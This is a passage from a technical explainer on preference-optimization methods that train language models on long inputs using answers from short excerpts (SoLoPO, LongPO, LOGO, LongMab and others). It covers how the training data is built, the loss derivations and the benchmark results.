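The chance is 97% when $p$ is 0.1 but only 48% when $p$ is 0.02. It is also low for very easy questions, at 28% when $p$ is 0.99.

### The redundancy hypothesis and the compression rate

Methods that use excerpts assume that most instructions concern only part of a long text. Sun and colleagues call this the redundancy hypothesis. They divide the text into relevant content $c_{\text{rel}}$ and irrelevant content $c_{\text{irr}}$. The long input $x_{\text{long}}$ contains both along with the instruction, and the short input $x_{\text{short}}$ contains only the relevant content and the instruction. The compression rate is the ratio of their lengths:

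$$\rho = \frac{|x_{\text{short}}|}{|x_{\text{long}}|}$$

The compression rate depends on the instruction as much as on the document. Suppose the notice period in a 40,000-token contract appears in a 400-token clause. A question about the notice period has a compression rate of about 1%, while an instruction to translate the contract has a rate of 100% because the translator needs every sentence.

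The hypothesis implies that a sufficient excerpt exists, but developers still have to find it. Chen and colleagues describe an ideal extractor that returns everything in a document that an instruction requires, but they concede that no practical extractor does this. When making training data, developers can avoid the search by starting with a passage and building the question or the document around it.

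### SoLoPO: marked passages and known answers

Sun and colleagues build their data from MuSiQue, a dataset of questions that require facts from several passages. The dataset marks those passages and supplies the correct answers. The pipeline, for the method they call SoLoPO, has five steps:

1. Take a question, its known answer and its supporting passages.
2. Add randomly chosen unrelated passages to build inputs of two lengths, which average 1.1K and 7.5K tokens.
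3. Have the model answer the question 32 times from the short input, reasoning step by step. A sampling temperature of 0.85 keeps the answers varied.
4. Mark an answer as correct if it contains the known answer as a string of text.
5. Pick one correct answer at random as the chosen one and one incorrect answer as the rejected one. Discard the question if all 32 answers are correct or all are incorrect.

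This produced 5,000 examples, each with a short input, a long input and one preference pair. A forward pass takes about 117 trillion operations over 7.5K tokens and about 16 trillion over 1.1K tokens, by the formula in the previous section. Without caching, sampling from the short inputs therefore takes roughly a seventh as much compute as sampling from the long ones.

The short inputs are on average about 15% as long as the long ones. Answering the questions may require even less text, because the same padding procedure produces both inputs and can leave distractors in the short ones too.

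In one published example, the question is when the institute that owned The Collegian, a student publication, was founded. The model has to identify the owner, Houston Baptist University, and then find its founding year, 1960. The chosen answer does both and ends with 1960. The rejected answer says that the passages do not explicitly link The Collegian to an institute and give no founding date. It ends with "No answer", the wording the prompt prescribes when the passages do not contain the answer.

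The same model wrote both answers from the same input of about a thousand tokens, so the rejected answer missed facts that were in that short input. This pair trains the model to combine facts from a short input, but the model has to learn to find them among 7,500 tokens from the part of SoLoPO's loss that uses the long input.

Training on this data could also make a model less likely to respond "No answer" when a document lacks the answer. Every question in the data can be answered from the passages, so "No answer" is always wrong and can appear only as a rejected response. This could add to the made-up answers that are already common on long inputs. Developers could counter this by removing the supporting passages from some examples and making "No answer" the chosen response.

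To compare the two sources, Sun and colleagues also built 5,000 pairs with answers sampled from the long inputs. For both sets, they favoured questions that yielded a pair at both lengths. This makes the training comparison fairer, but it hides the possible benefit that short inputs may yield pairs for questions the model never gets right at full length.

### LongPO: instructions written for a chunk

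LongPO needs no questions or answers to start from. Chen and colleagues took plain text from books, scientific papers and code, beginning with documents of 64K to 128K tokens:

1. Cut the document into chunks of up to 32K tokens and keep at most four of them, chosen at random.
2. Have the model write several instructions that a chunk can answer, and pick one at random.
3. Have the model carry out the instruction with only the chunk as input. This answer becomes the chosen one.
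4. Have it carry out the same instruction with the whole document as input. This answer becomes the rejected one.

Writing the instruction for the chunk replaces the ideal extractor. An example can combine instructions for several chunks of one document. After filtering out repetitive and censored answers, Chen and colleagues had 45,000 examples for Mistral-7B and 32,000 for Qwen2.5-7B. They then used the trained Mistral model to generate 16,000 examples from documents of up to 256K tokens and 2,500 from documents of up to 512K.

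The method works on almost any text and can produce open-ended instructions as well as factual questions. It still requires generating one answer from the full document for each instruction, but this takes far less compute than generating 32.

The chunks are short only compared with the documents. A full 32K chunk is a quarter of a 128K document and half of a 64K one. Qwen2.5-7B does much worse on RULER at 32K than at 4K, so chosen answers from chunks close to 32K may be unreliable too.

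### LOGO: chunks scored by shared names

In *LOGO*, Tang and colleagues used documents for which GPT-4 or another model had already written questions, so they had to find the text relevant to each question. They cut each document into 512-token chunks and used spaCy, a language-processing tool, to identify named entities such as people, places and organisations. They counted a chunk as relevant if it shared more than six entities with the question.

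In LOGO, the model writes the chosen answer from 16 relevant chunks and the rejected answers from 16 chunks that are either all irrelevant or a mixture of relevant and irrelevant. Tang and colleagues saw no effective way to detect bad answers to long inputs, so they included two rejected answers in each example to cover more kinds of error. They made 12,000 examples from 6,000 source documents. The training input also has 16 chunks, or 8,192 tokens, and LOGO changes the position numbers to make the input resemble a longer text.

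Counting shared names takes little compute, but it misses indirect connections. The Collegian question names only the publication, so a chunk about the founding of Houston Baptist University that never mentions The Collegian would share no entity with the question, and LOGO would treat it as irrelevant. The model would then have to write the chosen answer without the founding date. Even a chunk about The Collegian could pass the threshold only if repeated mentions count. A model can also sometimes answer a question about a famous person from memory, so an answer based on irrelevant chunks may be correct and still be used as the rejected one.

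### Choosing excerpts by trial and error

Duan, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Chunks as Arms*, judge chunks by the answers they lead to. Their method, LongMab, treats the choice of chunks as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler with a limited number of plays must choose between trying new slot machines, whose payouts are unknown, and returning to the best one so far. In LongMab, each chunk is a machine, and the payout is the quality of the answer.

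The method first gives the model the question, the full document and the correct answer, and asks for the evidence that supports the answer. Each chunk's starting value is its similarity to this evidence. In every round $t$, the program picks the chunks with the highest scores on

$$\mu_i + \alpha\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the estimated value of chunk $i$, $n_i$ is the number of times the program has used it, and $\alpha$ sets the weight on exploration. A tiny constant, omitted here, prevents division by zero. The model answers from those chunks alone, and the program scores the answer against the known one and updates the estimates. After the last round, the best-scoring answer becomes the chosen one and the worst-scoring answer the rejected one. Training then uses the full document.

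For example, when $\alpha = 1$ in round 10, a chunk used eight times with an estimated value of 0.6 scores 1.36. A chunk used once with an estimated value of 0.3 scores 2.45, so the program tries the less-used chunk first. The published update divides by the round number, whereas standard versions divide by the number of times the option has come up. If a chunk is first used in round 20, its estimate moves by only a twentieth of the difference between the new result and the old estimate, so the starting values matter more than usual.

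This search can find chunks that are useful only together, such as those containing the two facts in the Collegian question. But the first step needs the correct answer and a pass over the full document, and it relies on the model to find evidence there.

Duan and colleagues trained two models on MuSiQue questions padded to between 8K and 16K tokens. They compared LongMab with four other sources of preference pairs:

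- LongReward scores answers with a judge model.
- SeaLong prefers answers that agree with the model's other samples.
- LongFaith takes chosen answers from relevant passages and rejected ones from the full document.
- LOGO uses the entity scores described above.

The table gives averages over five question-answering tests. "Match" is the percentage of outputs that contain the correct answer, and F1 measures word overlap with that answer.

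| Source of pairs | Llama 3.1 8B, match | Llama 3.1 8B, F1 | Qwen2.5 7B, match | Qwen2.5 7B, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 33.2 | 41.0 | 32.0 | 33.3 |
| LongReward | 34.3 | 39.9 | 34.5 | 33.7 |
| SeaLong | 33.6 | 42.0 | 36.7 | 26.6 |
| LOGO | 34.1 | 42.7 | 34.4 | 37.9 |
| LongFaith | 34.8 | 43.2 | 34.9 | 34.2 |
| LongMab | 41.0 | 47.4 | 37.1 | 42.3 |

LongMab has the best average in every column. One of the five tests is MuSiQue itself, which favours a method trained on it, but the Llama model also gained 6 points in match rate on a test from *∞Bench*. Match rate needs a second measure because longer answers are more likely to contain the right string. With SeaLong, Qwen's match rate rose by nearly 5 points while its F1 fell by almost 7, as happens when a model writes longer answers.

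### What wrong labels do to training

The pipelines differ most in how they limit label noise, the share of pairs in which the rejected answer is better than the chosen one.

| Method | How it finds relevant text | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Check on the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SoLoPO | Marks in the dataset | Correct, from the short input | Incorrect, from the short input | Match with the known answer |
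| LongPO | Instruction written for a chunk | From the chunk | From the whole document | None |
| LOGO | Shared entities | From relevant chunks | From irrelevant or mixed chunks | None |
| LongMab | Repeated trials | Best-scoring | Worst-scoring | Match and overlap with the known answer |

Suppose a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is reversed at random. With the logarithmic loss of DPO, the expected loss for a margin $m$ is

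$$-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong at random, the expected loss is lowest at a margin of $m = \log\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$. With 20% of labels wrong, the best margin is 1.39, which corresponds to 80% confidence in the better answer. At the start of training, the average gradient then has the same direction as with clean labels but is $1 - 2\varepsilon$, or 60%, as large.

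Consistent errors are worse because the policy can learn them. In Subramanian's tests on short inputs, GPT-5.6 without reasoning was 11 points less accurate at judging when the more elaborate answer was the worse one than when it was the better one. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to pad its answers.

The noise in LongPO's preference labels depends on how much better the model does with the chunk than with the whole document. Suppose it answers correctly 80% of the time from the chunk and 50% of the time from the document, and the two results are independent. Then 40% of the pairs have a correct chosen answer and an incorrect rejected one, and 10% have the reverse. In the other 50%, both answers are correct or both are incorrect. If the model's accuracy on the document were also 80%, correct and reversed pairs would each make up 16% of the total, and the chosen answer would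 be no more likely to be correct than the rejected one.

The results are not independent, because a hard question is hard at both lengths. This produces more ties and fewer reversals. A tie can also be useful if the chunk-based answer is more complete or follows the instruction better, which a string match can't measure.

SoLoPO's check removes ties and most reversals, but it can be wrong. An answer can pass if it mentions 1960 and then settles on another year, or if it gives the right year after faulty reasoning. A correct answer can also fail because it phrases a name differently. The check suits short factual answers and is little use for summaries or advice.

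Sun and colleagues suggest that LongPO's unchecked labels may partly explain why it did worse than their own method. The most direct evidence about the data comes from a version of Qwen2.5-7B that they trained with LongPO's loss on their checked pairs. On *LongBench* question answering, this model scored 43.7, compared with 32.9 for the model Chen and colleagues released. But on the broader tasks of *LongBench v2*, it scored 29.6%, compared with 33.3% for the released model. The two training datasets also differ in size, length and subject, and the checked pairs closely resemble the *LongBench* question-answering tasks, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of either difference in scores comes from the labels.

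For tasks with no known answer, a judge can also work from an excerpt. In *LongRM*, Tang and colleagues made training data for judges by showing a strong model only the critical chunks of a document, recording its verdict, and restoring the rest. After this training and a further stage of preference optimization, Qwen3-8B's accuracy as a judge rose from 45% to 68% on summaries. On questions about long documents, it rose from 38% to 52%, which is barely better than guessing.

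## Training on the whole document with an answer taken from an excerpt

The simplest way to use pairs made from excerpts is to keep the two answers, replace the excerpt with the whole document and run ordinary DPO. The loss is unchanged, with $x_{\text{long}}$ as the input in every term. Given the full document, the policy learns to prefer the answer that a model gave when it had only the relevant text. The excerpt is not used in training, so it affects the policy only through the quality of the answers.

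Duan and colleagues trained this way. In one comparison, they sampled both answers from chunks found by LongMab's search, from chunks picked at random, or from the full text, and kept the DPO training and the padded texts the same. The table gives averages over their five question-answering tests.

| Source of both answers | Llama 3.1 8B, match | Llama 3.1 8B, F1 | Qwen2.5 7B, match | Qwen2.5 7B, F1 |
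|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chunks found by search | 41.0 | 47.4 | 37.1 | 42.3 |
| Random chunks | 35.8 | 44.2 | 34.7 | 38.8 |
| Full text | 35.9 | 45.1 | 33.1 | 39.5 |

Random chunks were about as good a source as the full text, so shortening the input helps only if the right passages survive.

### A reference model that reads the excerpt

Ordinary DPO has a weakness on long inputs that better answers can't fix. It is derived from an objective that penalizes the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Both models receive the same input, so if that input is a 128K-token document, the penalty keeps the policy's behaviour close to that of a model that handles such documents poorly.

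In LongPO, Chen and colleagues give the reference model the excerpt instead. They reason that a model equally good at all lengths would give the same distribution over answers in both cases, because the excerpt contains everything the instruction requires. The reference model's behaviour on the excerpt is then the best available stand-in for good behaviour on the document. Training should maximise

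$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x_{\text{long}}, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{\text{long}}) \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x_{\text{short}})\big)$$

From here the derivation follows DPO's. The best policy is the reference distribution on the short input, reweighted by the reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x_{\text{long}}) = \frac{1}{Z(x_{\text{long}}, x_{\text{short}})}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x_{\text{short}}) \exp\big(r(x_{\text{long}}, y)/\beta\big)$$

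The normalising sum $Z$ now depends on both inputs, but still not on the answer, so it cancels as before. The result is LongPO's loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LongPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_{\text{long}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x_{\text{short}})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x_{\text{long}})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x_{\text{short}})}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ comes from the chunk and $y_l$ from the whole document.

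### How the new reference shifts the margin

The reference scores are constants during training, so changing the reference model's input adds a fixed number to each pair's margin. Let $g_{\text{short}}$ be the reference model's log-probability for the chosen answer minus that for the rejected one, both on the short input, and $g_{\text{long}}$ the same difference on the long input. Then

$$m_{\text{LongPO}} = m_{\text{DPO}} - \beta\,(g_{\text{short}} - g_{\text{long}})$$

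Suppose the reference model gives the following log-probabilities, with $\beta = 0.1$:

| Input to the reference model | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −20 | −45 | 25 |
| Long | −35 | −25 | −10 |

The model strongly favours the chosen answer on the short input but favours the rejected one on the long input. The shift is −0.1 × (25 + 10) = −3.5. The next table shows the margin and the weight each loss puts on the pair at two points in training.

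| State of the policy on the long input | DPO margin | DPO weight | LongPO margin | LongPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training (−35 and −25) | 0 | 0.50 | −3.5 | 0.97 |
| Same scores as the reference on the short input (−20 and −45) | 3.5 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.50 |

When the policy does as well with the document as the reference model does with the excerpt, DPO has almost stopped learning from this pair, while LongPO still gives it half the maximum weight. The shift works like SimPO's target margin $\gamma$, except that each pair has its own margin.

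For any single pair, both losses push the probability of the chosen answer up and that of the rejected answer down, given the long input. The new reference changes only the strength of the push, and therefore which pairs dominate an update. Chen and colleagues generate both answers by always taking the most probable next token, so each answer tends to be probable on its own input and the shift is usually negative. The shift is largest where the rest of the document changes the model's preference most. This includes pairs in which the chunk led the model to a wrong answer, so the new reference does not protect against bad labels.

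The size of the shift also depends on $\beta$. The paper gives 0.1, but the training command in Chen and colleagues' released code uses 0.01. With 0.01, the shift in the example would be −0.35 and the starting weight would be 0.59, much closer to DPO's.

### Several instructions per document

When an example combines several chunks of one document, Chen and colleagues format it as a conversation, with the document first and the instructions and answers after it, so one pass over the long input covers several preference pairs.

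The published loss replaces each probability with the sum of the probabilities of the answers in all turns. If the formula is taken literally, the most probable answer would determine almost the entire sum. For example, if two answers had log-probabilities of −20 and −40, the second would add about two billionths as much as the first. The formula may instead be shorthand for adding the log-probabilities, which would treat the turns as one long answer.

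Chen and colleagues also add a likelihood term, because a model with no earlier training on long texts can become unstable on them. It is the ordinary next-token loss over the whole sequence $S$, which contains the document, the instructions and the chosen answers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{LongPO}} - \frac{1}{|S|} \log \pi_\theta(S), \qquad \lambda = 0.01$$

Even multiplied by the small $\lambda$, the preference loss gives each answer token more weight than the likelihood term does on long inputs. The likelihood term is an average over the sequence, so at 128K each token has a weight of about 0.0000076. In the preference loss, with $\beta = 0.1$ and a pair weight of 0.5, each answer token has a weight of 0.0005, about 65 times as much.

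The likelihood term takes extra memory, because it needs output scores at every position in the document.

### From 32K to 512K tokens

Chen and colleagues started with Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, which has a 32K-token context window. They adjusted its position encoding for longer texts and trained it on its own 45,000 examples of up to 128K tokens. The trained model then served as both the short-context model and the starting point for training on the 16,000 examples of up to 256K tokens and the 2,500 of up to 512K.

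Chen and colleagues number these as three iterations, but according to the code release, the 256K and 512K models both start from the 128K model. They made those two models during peer review and warn that the models may not have had enough tuning or data to converge.

The baselines use the same Mistral model and data. SFT trains on the chosen answers with the long input, while DPO trains on the pairs and gives the reference model the long input. The ∞Bench column averages summarization, open questions and multiple-choice questions. The RULER column leaves out the word-counting tasks. LongBench-Chat tests instruction-following on inputs of 10K to 100K tokens, and GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10.

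| Model | *∞Bench* | RULER | LongBench-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B before training | 13.8 | 66.4 | 4.10 |
| SFT, 128K | 30.0 | 73.2 | 4.25 |
| DPO, 128K | 24.6 | 65.6 | 4.08 |
| LongPO, 128K | 39.3 | 86.1 | 5.42 |
| LongPO, 256K | 39.7 | 86.2 | 5.48 |
| LongPO, 512K | 41.2 | 86.6 | 5.80 |

(The paper prints 25.56 as DPO's *∞Bench* average, but its three task scores average 24.56.)

LongPO gained 25.45 points on *∞Bench* in the first round. Much of that comes from teaching a model with a 32K context to work at all on inputs of more than 100K tokens, since SFT on the same answers gained 16 points. The 9-point difference between SFT and LongPO better measures what the preference loss adds. The longer versions improved only slightly, and the RULER results stop at 128K, so there is little evidence about inputs near 512K.

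Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 27.1 to 40.5 on *∞Bench*, though its LongBench-Chat score slipped from 5.80 to 5.75. Its average over all 13 RULER tasks shows where the improvement lies:

| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4K | 32K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before LongPO | 94.2 | 87.7 | 69.0 | 24.5 |
| After LongPO | 94.5 | 87.0 | 82.7 | 75.4 |

LongPO extended the range of lengths over which the model performs well, but all of the gain is above 32K, the maximum chunk length. This fits the method, because the chosen answers are only as good as the model's reading of a chunk. On tracing variables at 32K, the score fell from 96 to 86.

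### Short tasks and ablations

Training on long inputs often damages performance on short ones. SFT and DPO lowered Mistral's scores by 10 to 20 points on most short tasks. After LongPO, however, Mistral's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose from 59.15 to 59.99, and its scores on three other short multiple-choice tests moved by about 0.2 points or less. Qwen lost 0.6 points on MMLU and 1.5 on ARC-C, a set of science questions.

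The SFT comparison is not quite fair, because Chen and colleagues ran SFT at 40 times LongPO's learning rate, and larger steps can overwrite more of what a model knows. DPO used the same settings as LongPO apart from the reference input. It is unclear from the description whether DPO also kept the likelihood term. If it did not, the missing term explains some of DPO's deficit.

The ablations follow Mistral through training, using RULER's retrieval tasks for long inputs and short tasks for retention:

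- SFT on either the chosen or the rejected answers stayed below LongPO on long inputs throughout.
- DPO with the long-input reference did worse at both lengths, and its short-task scores fell quickly at the start.
- SFT on the chosen answers, with a penalty for drifting from the model's short-input behaviour, kept the short-task scores at their original level.
- LongPO without the likelihood term improved more slowly on long inputs.

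The third result is the clearest evidence for the short-input reference, since it preserved short-task performance even without any preference pairs.

Chen and colleagues also highlight that their 128K Mistral beat GPT-4 on *∞Bench*, by 39.3 to 34.8. Summarization accounted for over 90% of that difference, and the two models tied on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 was ahead on RULER and far ahead on LongBench-Chat, where it also graded the answers. The comparison is now historical, since the GPT-4 model dates from 2023. Google's Gemini 4 Argon, released in September 2026, has a window of 1 million tokens, as Artificial Analysis lists in *Gemini 4 Argon (high)*.

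### An outside rerun, and a score for every token

In *OPSDL*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) reran LongPO as a baseline for their own method, using 5,000 examples instead of 32,000. The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Training | RULER, average | RULER, 128K | *LongBench v2* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 25.1 | 26.2 |
| SFT on long inputs | 81.9 | 63.8 | 26.1 |
| LongPO | 83.3 | 61.3 | 27.5 |
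| OPSDL | 86.3 | 73.8 | 32.6 |

LongPO again produced a large gain at 128K, but this time SFT did slightly better at that length. SFT's average was still lower because it lost more on shorter inputs. Zhang and colleagues could not get LongPO to converge on models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. Their settings may have caused the failure, since they were promoting a competing method and used far less data, but neither paper shows LongPO working on a model larger than 7 billion parameters.

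OPSDL also relies on the model's behaviour on an excerpt, but drops the preference pairs. The policy writes an answer from the whole document, then the same model, given only the excerpt, scores each token of it:

$$A_t = \log \frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x_{\text{short}}, y_{<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x_{\text{long}}, y_{<t})}$$

Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive $A_t$ and lowers that of tokens with a negative one. If the year 1960 were a single token with a probability of 0.6 given the excerpt and 0.2 given the document, $A_t$ would be log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. Unlike a preference loss, which produces one number for a whole pair, $A_t$ shows which words the extra text made less likely. However, the policy has to generate new answers from the full document during training.

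*TransMem* (2026) similarly uses the excerpt to train an added memory module. A frozen model writes an answer from the excerpt alone, and the model with the module learns to match the frozen model's token probabilities while reading the full text.

### The same reference in video

Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) applied the short-input reference to video question answering in *LongVPO*. Their main base model, InternVL2.5-8B, had trained on inputs of at most about 32 frames, or roughly 8,000 tokens. They built 10,000 training examples, each by joining short clips into one long sequence. The question and the chosen answer come from one clip, the anchor, and a plausible wrong answer comes from the others.

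The policy processes the whole sequence, while the reference model processes only the anchor clip. The loss is LongPO's, with the anchor as the short input, plus a likelihood term on the chosen answer. Using only the anchor for the reference model assumes that the other clips contain nothing relevant, so Huang and colleagues removed clips that looked too similar to the anchor. When they added a similar clip instead, accuracy on MLVU, a long-video test, fell from 72.9% to 69.8%.

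A second stage uses 6,000 examples from real long videos, with questions that require information from several scenes. It returns to ordinary DPO, giving the reference model the full video. This reference model comes from the first stage and can already find relevant clips in a long video.

| InternVL2.5-8B, accuracy in % | LVBench | LongVideoBench | MLVU | Video-MME | MVBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
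| Average length of video | 68 min | 8 min | 11 min | 17 min | 16 s |
| Before training | 45.2 | 62.7 | 67.6 | 61.1 | 72.0 |
| After the first stage | 49.4 | 65.4 | 73.5 | 64.2 | 72.9 |
| After the second stage | 50.1 | 66.6 | 74.1 | 64.6 | 73.1 |

These scores are for up to 512 frames per video, although training used at most 128. Most of the gain came in the first stage, but part of it only recovered accuracy that the model had lost when given more frames. The untrained model had scored 64.2% on Video-MME with 64 frames, the same as the first-stage model with 512. Huang and colleagues give no error bars, so the smaller differences between stages may be noise. InternVideo2.5, a model already trained on long videos, also improved. It gained 3.6 points on LVBench but lost 0.6 on the short clips of MVBench.

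In an ablation, giving the reference model the full video lowered accuracy on both general and long-video tests. Training with the anchor-only reference took about 70% as long.

### What the short reference saves

LongPO needs no annotator or judge, and it shortens the reference model's two forward passes. If one unit of work is a forward pass over the full sequence, these two passes fall from 2 units to about 0.3 for Qwen2.5-7B with a 128K document and a 32K chunk. A DPO update then takes 6.3 units instead of 8, or 8.3 instead of 10 with activation checkpointing, which the released training command turns on. Even with a tiny excerpt, the saving could not exceed a quarter of the compute.

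The rest of the computation is in the policy, which still processes the whole document once for each answer. Chen and colleagues report a speed of 4,401 tokens per second at 128K on eight 80 GB A800 GPUs. If the 45,000 Mistral examples averaged 96K tokens, one pass through them would take about 12 days, or 23 if that speed counts the tokens of both sequences. At 512K, the speed was only 2,744 tokens per second, even with twice as many GPUs.

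Prefix sharing would also work with this loss, because both answers follow the same document. Each update would then need one long forward and backward pass through the policy, which would reduce the policy's share from 6 units to about 3.

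## Splitting the loss into a short-input part and a consistency part

LongPO shortens only the reference model's input, so the policy still learns by comparing two answers given the full document. SoLoPO (Sun et al., ICLR 2026) compares the answers given only a short excerpt. A second part of its loss, the consistency term, penalizes any difference between an answer's reward given the excerpt and its reward given the full document.

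Under one assumption about preferences, the ordinary full-length loss should never exceed a weighted sum of the two parts plus a constant. This justifies the split, because reducing both parts lowers an upper bound on the loss that full-length training would minimize directly.

### Three differences in place of one margin

Let $f(z) = -\log \sigma(z)$, so that a pair with margin $m$ has a loss of $f(m)$. Suppose the policy gives one pair these rewards:

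| Input | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | −0.6 | −1.4 | 0.8 |
| Long | −1.0 | −1.6 | 0.6 |
| Shift (long minus short) | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Call the two shifts $d_w$ and $d_l$. The long-input margin is then a sum of three differences:

$$m_{\text{long}} = \underbrace{r(x_{\text{long}},y_w) - r(x_{\text{short}},y_w)}_{d_w} + \underbrace{r(x_{\text{short}},y_w) - r(x_{\text{short}},y_l)}_{m_{\text{short}}} + \underbrace{r(x_{\text{short}},y_l) - r(x_{\text{long}},y_l)}_{-d_l}$$

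In the example, this is −0.4 + 0.8 + 0.2 = 0.6. Only the middle difference compares two answers, both on the short input. Each of the other two compares the same answer on the short and long inputs.

The function $f$ is convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function of an average is never larger than the average of the function's values. The sum of three differences is the average of three times each difference, so

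$$f(m_{\text{long}}) \le \tfrac{1}{3}\big[f(3d_w) + f(3m_{\text{short}}) + f(-3d_l)\big]$$

The left side is $f(0.6) \approx 0.44$. The right side is the average of $f(-1.2) \approx 1.46$, $f(2.4) \approx 0.09$ and $f(0.6) \approx 0.44$, or about 0.66, so the inequality holds. Most of the right side comes from the drop in the chosen answer's reward on the long input.

The two cross-length terms still have to become a distance. The proof draws both answers from the same pool, so it can combine the terms into one average over a single answer $y$ with shift $d$. For any $d$,

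$$f(3d) + f(-3d) \le 3|d| + 2\log 2$$

with equality when $d$ is zero. The theorem follows, in the form that applies to DPO and ORPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{long}} \le \tfrac{1}{3}\,\mathcal{L}^{(3)}_{\text{short}} + \mathbb{E}\,\big|r(x_{\text{short}},y) - r(x_{\text{long}},y)\big| + \tfrac{2}{3}\log 2$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{long}}$ is the expected preference loss on long inputs, and $\mathcal{L}^{(3)}_{\text{short}}$ is the expected loss on short inputs with every margin tripled. With SimPO's target margin $\gamma$, the last term becomes $\tfrac{2}{3}\log(1+e^{\gamma})$. The same steps work for other convex losses, including IPO's, which is the squared distance between the margin and a target, and SLiC's, which is zero once the margin is large enough.

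### The losses for DPO, SimPO and ORPO

In practice, Sun and colleagues drop the constant and the factors of 3, put an adjustable weight $\alpha$ on the consistency term, and apply that term to the chosen answer only:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SoLoPO}} = f(m_{\text{short}}) + \alpha\,\big|r(x_{\text{short}},y_w) - r(x_{\text{long}},y_w)\big|$$

Each preference method supplies its own reward. For DPO, the reward is $\beta$ times the log-ratio $\Delta$ of policy to reference model:

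$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta(x_{\text{short}},y_w) - \Delta(x_{\text{short}},y_l)\big]\Big) + \alpha\beta\,\big|\Delta(x_{\text{short}},y_w) - \Delta(x_{\text{long}},y_w)\big|$$

For SimPO, write $a(x,y)$ for the answer's average log-probability per token:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[a(x_{\text{short}},y_w) - a(x_{\text{short}},y_l)\big] - \gamma\Big) + \alpha\beta\,\big|a(x_{\text{short}},y_w) - a(x_{\text{long}},y_w)\big|$$

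If the rewards in the table came from SimPO with $\beta = 2$, the chosen answer would have an average log-probability of −0.3 on the short input and −0.5 on the long one. With $\gamma = 1.4$, the value used in the experiments, the preference part is $f(0.8 - 1.4) \approx 1.04$. With $\alpha = 1$, the consistency term adds 0.4, for a total of 1.44.

For ORPO, the reward is the log-odds $o(x,y) = \log\frac{P_\theta(y \mid x)}{1 - P_\theta(y \mid x)}$, and the loss keeps the imitation term on the short input:

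$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{ORPO}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(y_w \mid x_{\text{short}}) - \lambda\log\sigma\big(o(x_{\text{short}},y_w) - o(x_{\text{short}},y_l)\big) + \alpha\,\big|o(x_{\text{short}},y_w) - o(x_{\text{long}},y_w)\big|$$

The published formula omits ORPO's weight $\lambda$. The training settings list a coefficient of 0.1 for ORPO, which is probably this weight.

Log-odds magnify gaps between high probabilities. If the average token probability is 0.9 on the short input and 0.8 on the long one, the log-odds differ by 0.81, while the log-probabilities differ by only 0.12. When Sun and colleagues also tried a consistency term that compared plain log-probabilities, ORPO did clearly worse. Without averaging over tokens, the two versions would be almost identical, so the difference in results suggests that the training code averages, as Hong and colleagues do.

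### Reasoning over evidence and finding it

To answer a question about a long document, a model has to find the relevant passages and reason from them. Sun and colleagues assign one part of the loss to each of these abilities.

The preference part is meant to teach reasoning. The short input is mostly relevant text, so the two answers differ mainly in how well they use it. In the Collegian example, only the chosen answer connects the facts in the passages.

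The consistency term is meant to teach the policy to find the relevant passages in a long input. The policy can give the chosen answer the same reward on 7,500 tokens as on 1,100 only if it behaves as though the extra passages were absent. Sun and colleagues argue that this implicitly trains an internal mechanism that reduces the long input to the short one.

That effect is plausible, but equal rewards do not guarantee it. A policy that had memorised the answer to a training question would also give it the same probability at both lengths, without finding the relevant passage. Memorisation is probably limited, because training makes at most one pass through 5,000 examples. The policy also scores better on NIAH-Plus, where fictional names rule out answering from memory, which suggests that it learns to find passages.

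The consistency term can also miss changes in individual tokens, because it adds up the tokens' log-probabilities before taking the absolute value. In the OPSDL example, the log-probability of the token for "1960" is 1.1 lower given the document than given the excerpt. If the log-probabilities of the routine wording around it rise by a total of 1.1, the two changes cancel and the consistency term is zero. OPSDL would still detect the drop at "1960" because it scores every token separately.

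### The weight on the consistency term

The best values of $\alpha$ for Qwen2.5-7B were 3 with DPO and 1 with SimPO and ORPO. The best value for Llama 3.1 8B with ORPO was 4, and $\alpha$ was 1 throughout for Qwen2.5-14B. Sun and colleagues chose the values for the 7B and 8B models by their scores on *LongBench* question answering, which is also one of the paper's main tests.

Because the consistency term uses an absolute value, its gradient with respect to the gap is equally strong whether the gap is large or small. The preference part's gradient shrinks as the short-input margin grows. Late in training, the consistency term can therefore make up most of the update even when the gap is small.

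The term can close the gap from either side, by raising the chosen answer's score on the long input or by lowering it on the short input. Lowering it would damage short-context performance. According to Sun and colleagues, the preference part dominates and prevents this. The sizes of the two pulls don't bear that out. For the SimPO example, with $\alpha = 1$, a gradient step pushes the chosen answer's average log-probability in these directions:

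| Source of the push | Short input | Long input |
|---|---|---|
| Preference part | +1.29 | 0 |
| Consistency term | −2.00 | +2.00 |
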